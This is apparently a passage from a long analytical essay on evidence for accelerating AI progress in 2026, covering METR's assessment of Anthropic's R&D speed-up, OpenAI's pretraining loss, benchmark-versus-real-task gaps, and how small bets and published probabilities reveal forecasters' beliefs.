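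This is fairly good evidence of a speed-up, though probably weaker than those ratios suggest. The penalties treat the breakpoint as one ordinary parameter, but choosing the best of 5,000 dates gives the fit many chances to match noise. The size and date of the speed-up are also uncertain, with Epoch AI's 90% intervals running from 1.3 to 3.1 times and from March 2023 to August 2024.

That interval ends before September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, but reasoning models could still be the cause. If progress both jumped and sped up in September, two lines that have to meet can only fit the jump by starting the steeper line earlier. Epoch AI later compared eight curves without requiring the lines to meet, and the comparison favoured a jump combined with faster progress.

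### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR's estimate concerns a later speed-up at one company, Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the investigation. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for the work free of charge.

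METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a multiple closer to 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The recent rate is about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 before October 2025. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when models from every developer were included. To explain the gap, METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or that Anthropic may tune its models to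 benchmarks less than other companies do.

METR's graph includes several models that Anthropic had not released, under labels such as "Model 3". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that these recent internal models raised an earlier estimate in an Anthropic system card from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check most of the case. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it may not settle the question.

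Anthropic had seen signs of the speed-up earlier. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company publicly described AI as speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator. A factor of 2 is part of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

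### A jump with the Mythos models or a steeper slope

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a model family above Opus, in April 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated that Mythos Preview's gain on the index over Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, was worth 2.86 doublings of the time horizon, which would raise it from 12 hours to 87. METR's interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for an early version suggests a smaller jump, but METR's suite had too few long tasks to rule out a large one.

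A single jump can look like a steeper slope when there is only a year of data. Suppose Anthropic kept its old pace from October 2025 to October 2026, except for a jump halfway through that was worth $J$ extra months of progress. If its releases are evenly spaced and the new line has to start from the old trend, least squares gives an apparent speed-up of

$$1 + \frac{\int_6^{12} J\,t\,dt}{\int_0^{12} t^2\,dt} = 1 + 0.094J$$

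Making eight months of progress in two amounts to a jump of six months, which would make the fitted slope 1.56 times the old one even if the pace was the same before and after the jump. That ratio is inside METR's 95% interval. An apparent speed-up of 1.9 times would require a jump of almost ten months.

The models that came after Mythos Preview are therefore the best test. If there was only a jump, their scores should rise at the old pace. Mowshowitz thought the public models alone could fit this pattern, but the internal ones could not. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's graph in several ways and also found that a jump alone didn't fit. A jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fitted quite well. The ratio was 1.69 if the steeper slope began ten weeks after Mythos Preview, to allow time for the model to affect research.

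The three explanations can be compared by counting progress since October 2025 in months at the old pace:

| Explanation | April 2026, before Mythos Preview | April 2026, after | October 2026 | October 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope 1.9 times as steep | 11 | 11 | 23 | 46 |
| Jump of 11 months only | 6 | 17 | 23 | 35 |
| Jump of 6 months, then 1.63 times the slope | 6 | 12 | 22 | 41 |

All three nearly agree for October 2026, when METR finished its work, but they differ by five or six months for April 2026, where the evidence favours a jump. If progress had been 1.9 times as fast since October, the best models should have been about seven points above the old trend by April. Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4.7, another model from that spring, only about one point above the trend of its models up to Opus 4.6.

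But which models belong on the line is a matter of judgement. When dprkay left out the Mythos models, the remaining Anthropic models improved by 34.8 points a year, faster than the Mythos line. That rate can't last, because the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. Anthropic may have been using Mythos models to train the smaller ones, which would let these catch up for a while. dprkay tentatively thought that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice the old pace.

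### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge body of text. Its loss, or log-perplexity, on a text of $N$ tokens is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Apart from using natural logarithms instead of base 2, this is a forecaster's average log score with its sign reversed, so lower is better.

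In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on some of its own code that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two lines to these losses for METR and found a break in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast.

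gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, objected that METR should have considered a simpler explanation. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account the company fixed its problems and released a backlog.

Rough arithmetic shows that a backlog could be large enough to explain the acceleration. Suppose OpenAI improved at a normal pace for two years, stalled for two, and then made up the two lost years of progress in nine months while also making nine months of normal progress. Its average pace over the first four years would be half the normal pace. In the last nine months it would make 2.75 years of progress, or 3.7 times the normal pace. That is 7.3 times its earlier average, close to the 7.1 that METR found,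 without any lasting change in how fast OpenAI can improve. If gw is right, loss should fall more slowly once the backlog is used up.

The loss and the capability indexes also broke at different times. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and so does not affect pretraining loss (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). So the ECI sped up in 2024 while OpenAI's loss barely moved.

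In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's loss broke from its trend, but the ECI and METR's own index, the MCI, did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) covers a METR note from 5 December about why this happened. METR's researchers suggested, only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how well they use longer output. Someone who had predicted "a trend break in 2026" would have been right if they meant OpenAI's loss and wrong if they meant the ECI or the MCI.

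### Benchmark scores and real work

Time horizons give a partial check on the AECI result. Both dprkay and the analysis of Mythos Preview assume that each point on the index is worth a fixed number of doublings of the time horizon, so an index rising 1.9 times as fast should make time horizons double 1.9 times as fast too. The longest horizon was about 5 hours in November 2025 and about 40 hours in METR's results a year later. That is one doubling every four months, roughly the pace before October 2025. The longest horizon would have reached about 260 hours at 1.9 times that pace, and about 90 hours at the 1.4 times that METR found for all developers.

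METR's horizons for long tasks could easily be wrong by a factor of two, so 40 hours doesn't rule out 90, though it is harder to reconcile with 260. But Kinniment and colleagues tested only public models, and part of the evidence for the 260-hour figure came from Anthropic's unreleased models.

The index may also distort the trend. dprkay suspected that ECI-style scores tend to form straight lines because people design new benchmarks in response to the latest models, and companies train models with benchmarks in mind. The apparent break could also be noise, since the error bars are large. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that the three measures on which it found acceleration all concentrate on programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning because answers are easy to check. WeirdML, the one measure on which it found no acceleration, gives a model only five attempts to submit working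 code and no outside tools.

Naam's comparison of benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's internal tasks is a broader version of this criticism. Naam found that, for the same models at 80% success, horizons estimated from the ECI were 33 times as long as on OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times as long as on Google's.

A gap of that size matters a lot to anyone planning to hand work over to AI, but it doesn't show that the trend is wrong. If real horizons were always a thirtieth as long as measured ones, both would double at the same rate. Naam's more relevant claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend implied. Four months is a short period to measure growth over, as the forecasts from 2025 showed.

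One reply was that some of the employees' requests are impossible, which could explain part of the gap. If 15% of them were impossible, an AI would have to complete 94% of the rest to succeed at 80% overall. On the success curve METR fitted to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the odds of success are roughly the 50% horizon divided by the task length. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1 and 94% means 16 to 1, so the measured 80% horizon would be about four times too short. Correcting for this would still leave an eight- to tenfold gap, and a constant share of impossible tasks wouldn't make the gap grow.

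Another reply was that Anthropic, the only company whose speed-up METR estimated in this detail, might be far ahead of the other two companies. METR also limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks, so METR and Naam could both be right.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR thought that factors other than AI probably influenced the start of the acceleration in late 2025. Its 80% figure referred to the acceleration under way by autumn 2026. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but Anthropic redacted the reasons for attributing most of the effect to AI. METR also quoted an Anthropic researcher who preferred an explanation that Anthropic redacted, leaving only the label "non-AI factor".

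Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, argued that a speed-up of 2 would require AI to raise researchers' productivity far more than twofold. Capabilities depend on both training compute and algorithms, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labour, so the required productivity gain is the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9. Later ideas are also harder to find, which brings the total to perhaps 10. Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about 12.

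The same reasoning shows why an earlier warning sign seemed less dramatic. In July, METR (2026) considered a scenario in which coding agents let Anthropic's researchers produce 8 times as much code. If coding had taken half their time, their total output would be $8^{0.5}$, or 2.8, times as high under one standard economic model. By Cotra's square rule, that would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.7. Overall progress would be only about 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast, because training compute would still grow at its old rate.

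nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, proposed a cause that doesn't need AI researchers at all. On the ECI, the 2024 break was mostly a break in OpenAI's own trend, and Anthropic's models showed no sign of it. Anthropic's trend then roughly doubled its slope in late 2025. So each company sped up once, by about the same factor, perhaps when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. AI coding agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's speed-up, so it seems odd to need them for a similar one at Anthropic.

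This explanation fits the smaller figure for all developers better than a general AI-driven acceleration does. It would also explain why the speed-up started before the most capable models existed. It is harder to reconcile with dprkay's tentative finding that the slope kept rising during 2026, since a single change in training methods should produce a single change in pace. nostalgebraist's explanation will look stronger if Anthropic's slope now stays constant, while METR's will look stronger if that slope keeps steepening and other companies' slopes do too.

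Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that people who doubt AI caused the acceleration still have to explain it. If AI supplied little extra research labour, a given amount of research effort must produce more progress than people thought. That would make a future feedback loop stronger once AI did supply the labour.

### Who had predicted it

Before METR's report, the people who had thought most about AI-driven acceleration generally expected less of it than the report found. In spring 2026, Todd raised the possibility that a break had begun in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* He judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress by much. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* described the evidence that Mythos was accelerating research as "extremely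 limited". Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one.

Lifland and colleagues of the AI Futures Project called the result "very unexpected". They took METR's figures to imply that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Their forecasts from August allow an unusually direct check:

| Forecast | Made in | What it said | Probability |
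|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | AI-driven speed-up reaches 1.7 around April 2027 | None for this step |
| METR and Forecasting Research Institute survey | 2025 | Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% (experts), 8% (superforecasters) |
| Greenblatt | Before METR's report | Speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026 | None reported |
| Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures model | August 2026 | AI-driven speed-up of at least 1.7 in November 2026 | Under 4% |

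*AI 2027* came closest to predicting both the size and the cause of the acceleration, though it was a scenario and its date was about five months too late. By August 2026, even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of the team's, gave a very low probability to a speed-up this early. If METR's central estimate is right, the model's forecast has a base-2 log score below −4.6. If the overall speed-up was actually a factor of 1.3, which METR would not have found surprising, AI would account for a factor of only about 1.24, and the forecast would look reasonable.

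The team shortened its forecasts sharply, and METR's report was the largest single reason. Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish member, had given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029. Now every member thought one was likely in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

To get one of the new forecasts, they kept only the runs of their model that matched a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those runs was February 2027, while simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The February date depends on a small share of the runs from a model that had just predicted poorly, and the team was exploring why. It also treats the 1.7 as known. Someone who at first gave such a speed-up a 4% chance would need evidence favoring it by 24 to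 1 to reach even odds, and an estimate with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 may not be that strong. Adding the condition that the speed-up was 1.2 in May moved the forecast later.

Mowshowitz was surprised that so many people were surprised. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its system card for Opus 5.5, and staff at the companies had been warning of short timelines. People could detect the break from those signs before METR published its estimate, but the signs appeared after the acceleration had begun, so noticing them in September was not a prediction. Epoch AI also detected the 2024 break after it happened, using data that ran 20 months past the date it identified.

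A forecaster can also get the break right and the cause wrong. Kokotajlo's March 2025 forecast that time horizons would speed up did not depend on AI speeding up research, so a speed-up that came mainly from automated research would not support his argument. Conversely, METR (2026) warned in May that Anthropic's risk report had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. METR had identified the mechanism it later found most likely, but it gave no size, date or probability.

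## Small bets as evidence of what people believe

Few of the people surprised by the 2026 acceleration had put a dated probability on it. Arguments about AI progress often end with one person challenging another to bet, usually for a small sum, which at least forces both to commit to something. A small bet can show whether a person thinks an event is more or less likely than the odds imply, if they care about the money and the terms match what they claim. A smaller stake removes some distortions, mainly the fear of a large loss, but it also makes betting for show cheaper.

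### The case for betting

The philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote in *Truth and Probability* (1926) that the established way to measure a belief is to propose a bet and find the lowest odds the person will accept. The statistician Bruno de Finetti turned this into a definition in 1937. In a simple version, a person names a price for a ticket that pays one dollar if an event happens, and an opponent then chooses whether to buy or sell the ticket at that price. The price is the person's credence.

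Letting the opponent choose the side gives the person a reason to name a price equal to their credence. If their credence is $q$ but they name a different price $\pi$, the opponent can pick the side on which the person expects to lose $|q-\pi|$ dollars. De Finetti also showed that if someone's credences break the rules of probability, an opponent can guarantee that they lose money. For example, someone who pays 60 cents for a ticket on a trend break and 50 cents for a ticket on no trend break spends $1.10 on a pair that always pays one dollar.

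Economists later argued for public bets on disputed claims. In *Could Gambling Save Science?* (1995), Robin Hanson proposed betting markets on scientific questions, which would show the current consensus through their odds and reward people who were right early. In 2012, the election forecaster Nate Silver, who gave Barack Obama roughly an 80% chance of winning, offered an even-money $1,000 bet to the television host Joe Scarborough, who called the race a toss-up. The loser would give the money to charity. The public editor of *The New York Times*, which published Silver's forecasts, disapproved. The economist Alex Tabarrok defended Silver in a post called *A Bet Is a Tax on Bullshit*, arguing that pundits can usually exaggerate without penalty but risk losing money when they bet.

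Silver's offer was a fairly weak test of his forecast, though. An even-money bet shows only that he put Obama's chance above 50%, and anyone who thought the race was a toss-up could have accepted without expecting to lose money.

People who argue about AI also bet for other reasons. *Betting*, a topic page on the EA Forum, lists signalling how strongly someone holds a view, finding the point on which two people really disagree, and challenging a critic who seems insincere. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes a bet about human extinction by the end of 2027. Colbourn considered the signal an important part of the bet, and a commenter thought he could have got far better odds elsewhere.

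The bets a forecaster offers may not show whether they believe their forecast. One EA Forum reader asked a forecaster who had predicted superintelligence by April 2028 to bet on something that would happen before 2028. The forecaster was less sure about such near-term bets and instead offered one on US economic growth reaching 10% in at least one of the next 15 years. The reader concluded that the forecaster was extremely risk-averse, did not believe the forecast, or had left out important qualifications. The offer alone couldn't show which explanation was right.

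### Small bets on time horizons

Yudkowsky and Christiano bet only recognition on the Olympiad, and Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet at most $1,000 on their list of milestones. Small bets on METR's time horizons have mostly used play money. One Manifold market, on the longest horizon among models released by February 2026, had 91 traders.

Comments on another market, *Best METR time horizons in 2026*, show that the size of a bet can be a poor guide to what a trader believes. One trader placed an order for 50 units of play money on "no" that would go through only if the market's probability was at least 65%, so they apparently thought the true chance was lower. But they also asked whether they were misinformed about the doubling time, which they remembered as seven months. The question is more informative than the bet because it shows that the trader was relying on METR's original trend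 and wasn't confident that it still applied. Another trader staked 1,500 units, 30 times as much, "just for kicks". Because METR's November figure was about 40 hours, a bet against any threshold up to 32 hours would have lost.

In 2025 Manifold traders could also back either Kokotajlo or a sceptic named Wyeth, who expected progress to stall at horizons of 4 to 16 hours. The market favoured Kokotajlo. One participant called shares in Wyeth a great bargain but held off buying any to see where the price would settle. The trades therefore did not reflect that participant's opinion.

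A sceptic said they had offered the *AI 2027* team a cash bet on nearly the same question, whether horizons for realistic software tasks would pass 8 to 16 hours, and that nobody had taken it up. The team had publicly invited critics to bet, but the lack of a deal doesn't show that it lacked confidence, since it may have been busy or disliked the terms. The bet would probably have been hard to settle because of the word "realistic". METR's measured horizons passed 16 hours in 2026, while Naam's estimates from OpenAI's and Google's internal tasks were still in minutes.

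Some sceptics don't want to bet on horizons. When one EA Forum user suggested betting on whether METR's trend would stop or accelerate, another replied that the measure was practically meaningless as a sign of progress towards AGI. Someone with that view could expect the trend to continue for years and still think AGI was far away, so whether they took the bet would show little about their timelines.

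### The bets on an AI crash

The most thoroughly documented example concerns the AI market rather than a benchmark. In 2025 Remmelt offered a one-year bet that there would be an AI crash. He would pay $3,125 if there was no crash and receive $25,000 if there was. He described these as odds of 1 to 7, which imply 12.5%, but the sums he gave imply

$$\frac{3{,}125}{3{,}125 + 25{,}000} = 11.1\%$$

He set his stake at an eighth of $25,000, but it should have been an eighth of the whole pot. To match odds of 1 to 7, he would have had to risk $3,571.

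Both figures are far below what he believed. When a reader asked why he was offering such poor odds, he said he wanted to profit. Elsewhere he had guessed a 40% chance of a crash that year, though without precise criteria, and he said his estimate would be lower if a few specific measures decided the question. At 40%, his expected profit would have been $8,125 on a stake of $3,125, and anyone who inferred his estimate from the offer would have been too low by a factor of more than three.

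The bet he eventually made was with a forecaster and trader called Marcus. Remmelt and Marcus agreed on $5,000 against $25,000, which implies 16.7%. Remmelt would win if at least two of three things happened by the end of 2026:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 was below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 was below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data-centre revenue in any quarter was below $8.5 billion.

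They also published their credences. Remmelt thought he had about a 25% chance of winning, and Marcus thought Remmelt had about a 4% chance.

These figures determine every bet that would have suited both. Call the total pot $T$ and the implied probability $\pi$. A person with credence $p$ who bets on the event expects to gain $(p-\pi)T$, and an opponent with credence $q$ expects to gain $(\pi-q)T$. Both are positive whenever

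$$q < \pi < p$$

so any implied probability between 4% and 25% would do. Against Marcus's $25,000, Remmelt could have staked anything from $1,042 (odds of 24 to 1) to $8,333 (odds of 3 to 1). At the stake they chose, Remmelt expected to gain $2,500 and Marcus $3,800. They would have expected equal gains at 14.5%, the average of their credences, which means a stake of about $4,240.

The bet alone would have shown much less, because accepting odds only sets a limit on how likely the bettor thinks the outcome is. Remmelt could have accepted the same odds with a probability of 17% or 90% in mind.

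The bet also shows only what Remmelt believed when he agreed to it. He later lowered his estimate to one in eight, because he found it hard to imagine so many paying customers leaving while revenues were growing. At that credence he expected to lose $1,250, but he kept the bet. Anyone who then took it as his current view would have overestimated his credence. By early December 2026 the companies were nowhere near any of the three thresholds, so Marcus was almost certain to win.

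The terms of the bet also stopped matching the disagreement behind it. Remmelt thought the most likely crash was a fall in investment, with customers mostly continuing to pay for subscriptions, and a reader pointed out that such a crash wouldn't meet conditions based on revenue. Remmelt had suggested measures of investment, but Marcus wanted to avoid anything that interest rates or tariffs might move, or that one huge funding round for a company such as SpaceX could distort. Remmelt accepted indirect criteria partly because he was asking for high odds. His 25% was therefore his credence in a collapse of revenue, and he probably thought a crash in his own sense of the word was more likely than that.

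### What changes as the stake shrinks

Ramsey thought his method was basically sound but inexact, because an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many, some people enjoy or dislike gambling, and the offer of a bet may itself change a person's opinion. De Finetti avoided the first problem by assuming small stakes. In a note to the 1964 English translation of his paper, he acknowledged another weakness, that the opponent may be better informed.

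Small stakes solve only some of these problems, as a calculation with the crash bet's 5-to-1 odds shows. A person who cares only about expected dollars should accept those odds at any credence above 16.7%. The table gives the lowest credence at which a person should accept under other assumptions, for the real stakes and for stakes a thousandth as large.

| Assumption | $5,000 to win $25,000 | $5 to win $25 |
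|---|---|---|
| Only expected dollars matter | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Has $10,000 and values each doubling of wealth equally | 35.6% | 16.7% |
| Winning or losing also changes their reputation by $100 | 16.9% | 45.7% |
| One potential opponent in four already knows the answer | 21.1% | 21.1% |
| Money is worth half as much if the event happens | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| Money is worth twice as much if the event happens | 9.1% | 9.1% |

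Because people are risk averse, two people with the same credence could respond differently to a bet just because one is richer. Someone with $10,000 in savings and a credence of 25% should accept the small bet but refuse the large one, because losing half their savings would hurt too much. With $100,000 in savings, they should accept the large bet at any credence above 18.7%. In a discussion about explosive economic growth, one person thought $10,000 might be too little to justify the effort of a bet, while the other said $50,000 was a large part of their savings.

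Reducing the stakes while keeping the odds can solve this. After the crash bet was announced, two readers discussed whether US unemployment would average more than 8% in 2027. One proposed risking $10,000 against the other's $5,000, and the other asked to reduce the stakes to $2,000 against $1,000. Both versions imply a probability of one third. *Betting* lists the resulting wager, between Grilo and the superforecaster David Manheim.

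Small bets also tie up little money. The lost interest is the same percentage of any stake, but at 5% a year it comes to 25 cents on $5, which is too little to put anyone off.

**Reputation.** In the table, someone who wins gains as much standing as $100 would be worth to them, and someone who loses forfeits the same amount. This barely affects the large bet but completely changes the small one. The general threshold is

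$$p = \frac{a + r}{a + b + 2r}$$

where $a$ is the stake, $b$ the possible winnings and $r$ the value of the change in reputation. As $a$ and $b$ shrink, $p$ approaches one half whatever the odds. If onlookers remember who lost and forget the odds, a token bet at 5 to 1 works almost like an even bet for prestige.

Reputation can also push people to accept bets they expect to lose. Someone who would pay $3 to look like a person who backs their opinions should accept an even $10 bet at a credence as low as 35%, though a $1,000 bet would still require nearly 50%. When a reader praised the size of the crash bet, Marcus explained that small bets let people signal cheaply and that larger amounts make them at least a little more serious. The reader who had asked why a $50-to-$250 bet wouldn't be enough said that seriousness depends on the stake relative to the person's income, so the dollar amount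 alone can make rich bettors look more serious than they are.

The table's calculation assumes that people who know the answer accept only bets they will win, while everyone else always accepts. An acceptance therefore lowers the bettor's chance of winning. If the bettor's credence is 25% and a quarter of potential opponents know the answer, the chance of winning an accepted bet falls to 20%. If half of them know it, the chance falls to 14.3%, and the bet is no longer worth making. A small stake doesn't change the calculation, though few experts would look for $5 bets. Marcus described himself as an experienced trader looking to make a profit, and Remmelt acknowledged that Marcus had thought the bet through carefully.

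**Money that changes value.** If AI transforms the world or ends it, winnings from a bet on that event may be worth little. When money is worth $k$ times as much if the event happens as it is otherwise, the threshold is

$$p = \frac{a}{a + kb}$$

Dividing both $a$ and $b$ by a thousand leaves $p$ unchanged. At $k = 0$, no credence short of certainty justifies the bet, however small it is. Remmelt was in the opposite position, because he planned to give any winnings to someone who would organise communities against weakened AI companies and so had a use for the money precisely if he won. If that made a dollar worth twice as much to him, he could sensibly have accepted with a credence of 10%. The statisticians Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler showed in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (1988) that such outside interests can distort the probabilities people reveal through both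 scoring rules and bets.

**Disputed terms.** A common misfortune on prediction markets is to make a prescient bet but lose it on a technicality. Traders have coined the word "rulescuck" for someone this happens to, according to *Mantic Monday*, a column on Astral Codex Ten. A small stake makes a dispute less costly, but it also gives the parties less reason to write careful terms.

Bundled conditions can deter even people who agree with the bettor. In *zeshen's Shortform*, zeshen sides with a wager that AI will not have upended the US economy by February 2029, except for one condition. The wager requires that unemployment be at most 18%, that output stay between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level, and that no official occupational category lose half its jobs. zeshen thinks the last condition could easily fail because some categories are small. Someone who gave that condition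 a 40% chance of being met should refuse an even bet that all of them will be, even if they were certain of the others, and their refusal would look like a belief in rapid upheaval.

Challengers also often propose bets on a consequence of a claim instead of the claim itself. One blogger gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027. A reader replied that the blogger should therefore accept 3-to-1 odds on employment in those jobs collapsing by the end of that year. But the blogger had also given only a 25% chance that AI would be doing half of these jobs within three years of becoming able to. If the two are independent, the chance of both is about 6%. Fair odds would then be 15 to 1 with a deadline around 2030, so the reader's offer was a bad bet for the blogger.

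### A bet or a published probability

A published probability is more precise than a bet. Remmelt's "roughly a quarter" and Marcus's 4% show how far apart they were, while their bet shows only that 16.7% was between their estimates. Published probabilities also allow finer scoring. Marcus scores 0.36 bits more than Remmelt if no crash occurs, and Remmelt scores 2.6 bits more than Marcus if one does.

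A small bet at very long odds reveals almost nothing about what the bettor believes. In the discussion of knowledge work, someone proposed betting $10 to win $10,000 that unemployment among college graduates would rise above 20% by the end of 2027. Those odds imply a probability of only 0.1%, so a person trying to make money would accept the bet whether they thought the probability was 0.2% or 50%.

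Tabarrok's tax is meant to answer the objection that stating a probability costs nothing, but the tax on a token bet is tiny. Suppose someone's real credence in a crash is 10%, and they take the 5-to-1 bet to look more worried than they are. Their expected loss is the gap between 16.7% and 10%, multiplied by the pot, which is $2,000 at Remmelt's stakes and $2 if the bet is $5 against $25. Plenty of people would pay $2 to impress an audience. A small stake therefore removes most of the financial reason to refuse a bad bet, along with the financial reason to refuse a good one.

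Even so, a small bet requires two opponents to agree on an event and a deadline, and they may discover that they disagree about less than they thought. A bet is also harder to abandon quietly than a published forecast. When Remmelt changed his mind, he publicly admitted that he expected to lose his bet, whereas a forecaster with no bet might have stopped mentioning the earlier figure.

Some probability estimates are hard to turn into bets. Hilton thinks a superexponential fit deserves no more than about 5% weight, but no single measurement can settle which curve to extrapolate. Cotra's March guess of over 100 hours was conditional on METR being able to build suitable tasks, which she doubted. A published forecast can simply state that condition, but bettors would have to agree on who gets paid if the tasks are never built.

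For most arguments about benchmark trends, it is therefore better to publish a probability with the exact terms, and to add a small bet if someone disagrees. A forecaster can reveal more by quoting two prices. Someone willing to bet on an event at 20% and against it at 30% probably has a credence between the two. Narrowing the gap makes the statement more precise but leaves less margin against a better-informed opponent.

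### Language models betting a fictional currency

*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) describes an experiment with language models that separates the size of a stake from the value of the money. Three models (Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking) predicted whether six other models would correctly answer 100 mathematics and logic questions. The predictors saw each question and a short description of each model, but not the model's name. They made their predictions in four rounds of 25 questions and received the results after each of the first three.

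In the control runs, the predictors only answered yes or no. In the betting runs, they also staked between 1 and 100,000 units of an invented currency, LLMCoin, on each prediction at even odds. They started with a million coins and were told to end with as many as possible. Each predictor completed three runs of each kind, which gave 5,400 predictions with stakes and 5,400 without.

Betting didn't clearly make the models more accurate. They were right 81.5% of the time with stakes and 79.1% without, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). But larger stakes went with more accurate predictions:

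| Stake in LLMCoin | Number of bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 74% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 99% |

Only two of the 170 largest bets lost. The bets showed something about the models' confidence even though the coins could buy nothing.

Part of the link between stake size and accuracy could come from timing. In the betting runs, the predictors' accuracy rose from 75% in the first round to 87% in the fourth, while their average bankroll grew from 1 million coins to about 4.2 million at the start of the fourth. Each predictor had to spread its bankroll over 150 bets per round, so the average stake could be at most about 6,700 coins in the first round and 28,000 in the fourth. Large bets were therefore more common in later rounds, when predictions were more accurate. Todasco's table combines all four rounds,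 so it doesn't show how strongly stakes tracked accuracy within a single round.

Small stakes also didn't mean that a model was close to guessing. Predictions with a 74% chance of being right earn an average profit of 48% at even odds, so a model trying to maximise its coins would have staked more on them if it had coins to spare. With a limited bankroll, a small stake mostly means that other bets looked better. In one run, Qwen staked one coin on every prediction in the first round and got 70% of them right. Those 150 equal bets make up about a sixth of the smallest stake category, but they don't show which predictions Qwen was most confident in.

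The experiment also didn't compare stakes with stated probabilities. The control runs asked only for a yes or no, so the stakes were bound to add information if the models could gauge their own confidence at all. Asking each model for a percentage might have worked as well or better, and Todasco suggests that later work score such percentages with the Brier or log score.

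## Who gets credit for a correct forecast

Most forecasters never bet, and they gain a reputation when someone rereads an old forecast and decides how much of it came true. A much-discussed example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay that Daniel Kokotajlo published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. An independent grader found that 19 of its 35 claims about 2022 to 2024 were right. This is less impressive than it looks, because nobody wrote down in 2021 how likely each claim was, and the best of 100 forecasters with average skill would probably have done better.

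### Grading "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo wrote the essay as a story. He described 2022 as realistically as he could, assumed that it had happened, then did the same for 2023, and so on through 2026. In the story, text predictors become chatbots, which then learn to write "notes to self" before answering, much like chain-of-thought reasoning. Later, several AIs work together in "bureaucracies", much like today's teams of agents.

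In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, Jonny Spicer (2025) graded the first three years of the story. He listed every statement that could reasonably count as a prediction and scored each for correctness and difficulty. Correctness ran from 0 (wrong) through 1 (ambiguous or a near miss) to 2 (right). Difficulty ran from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on).

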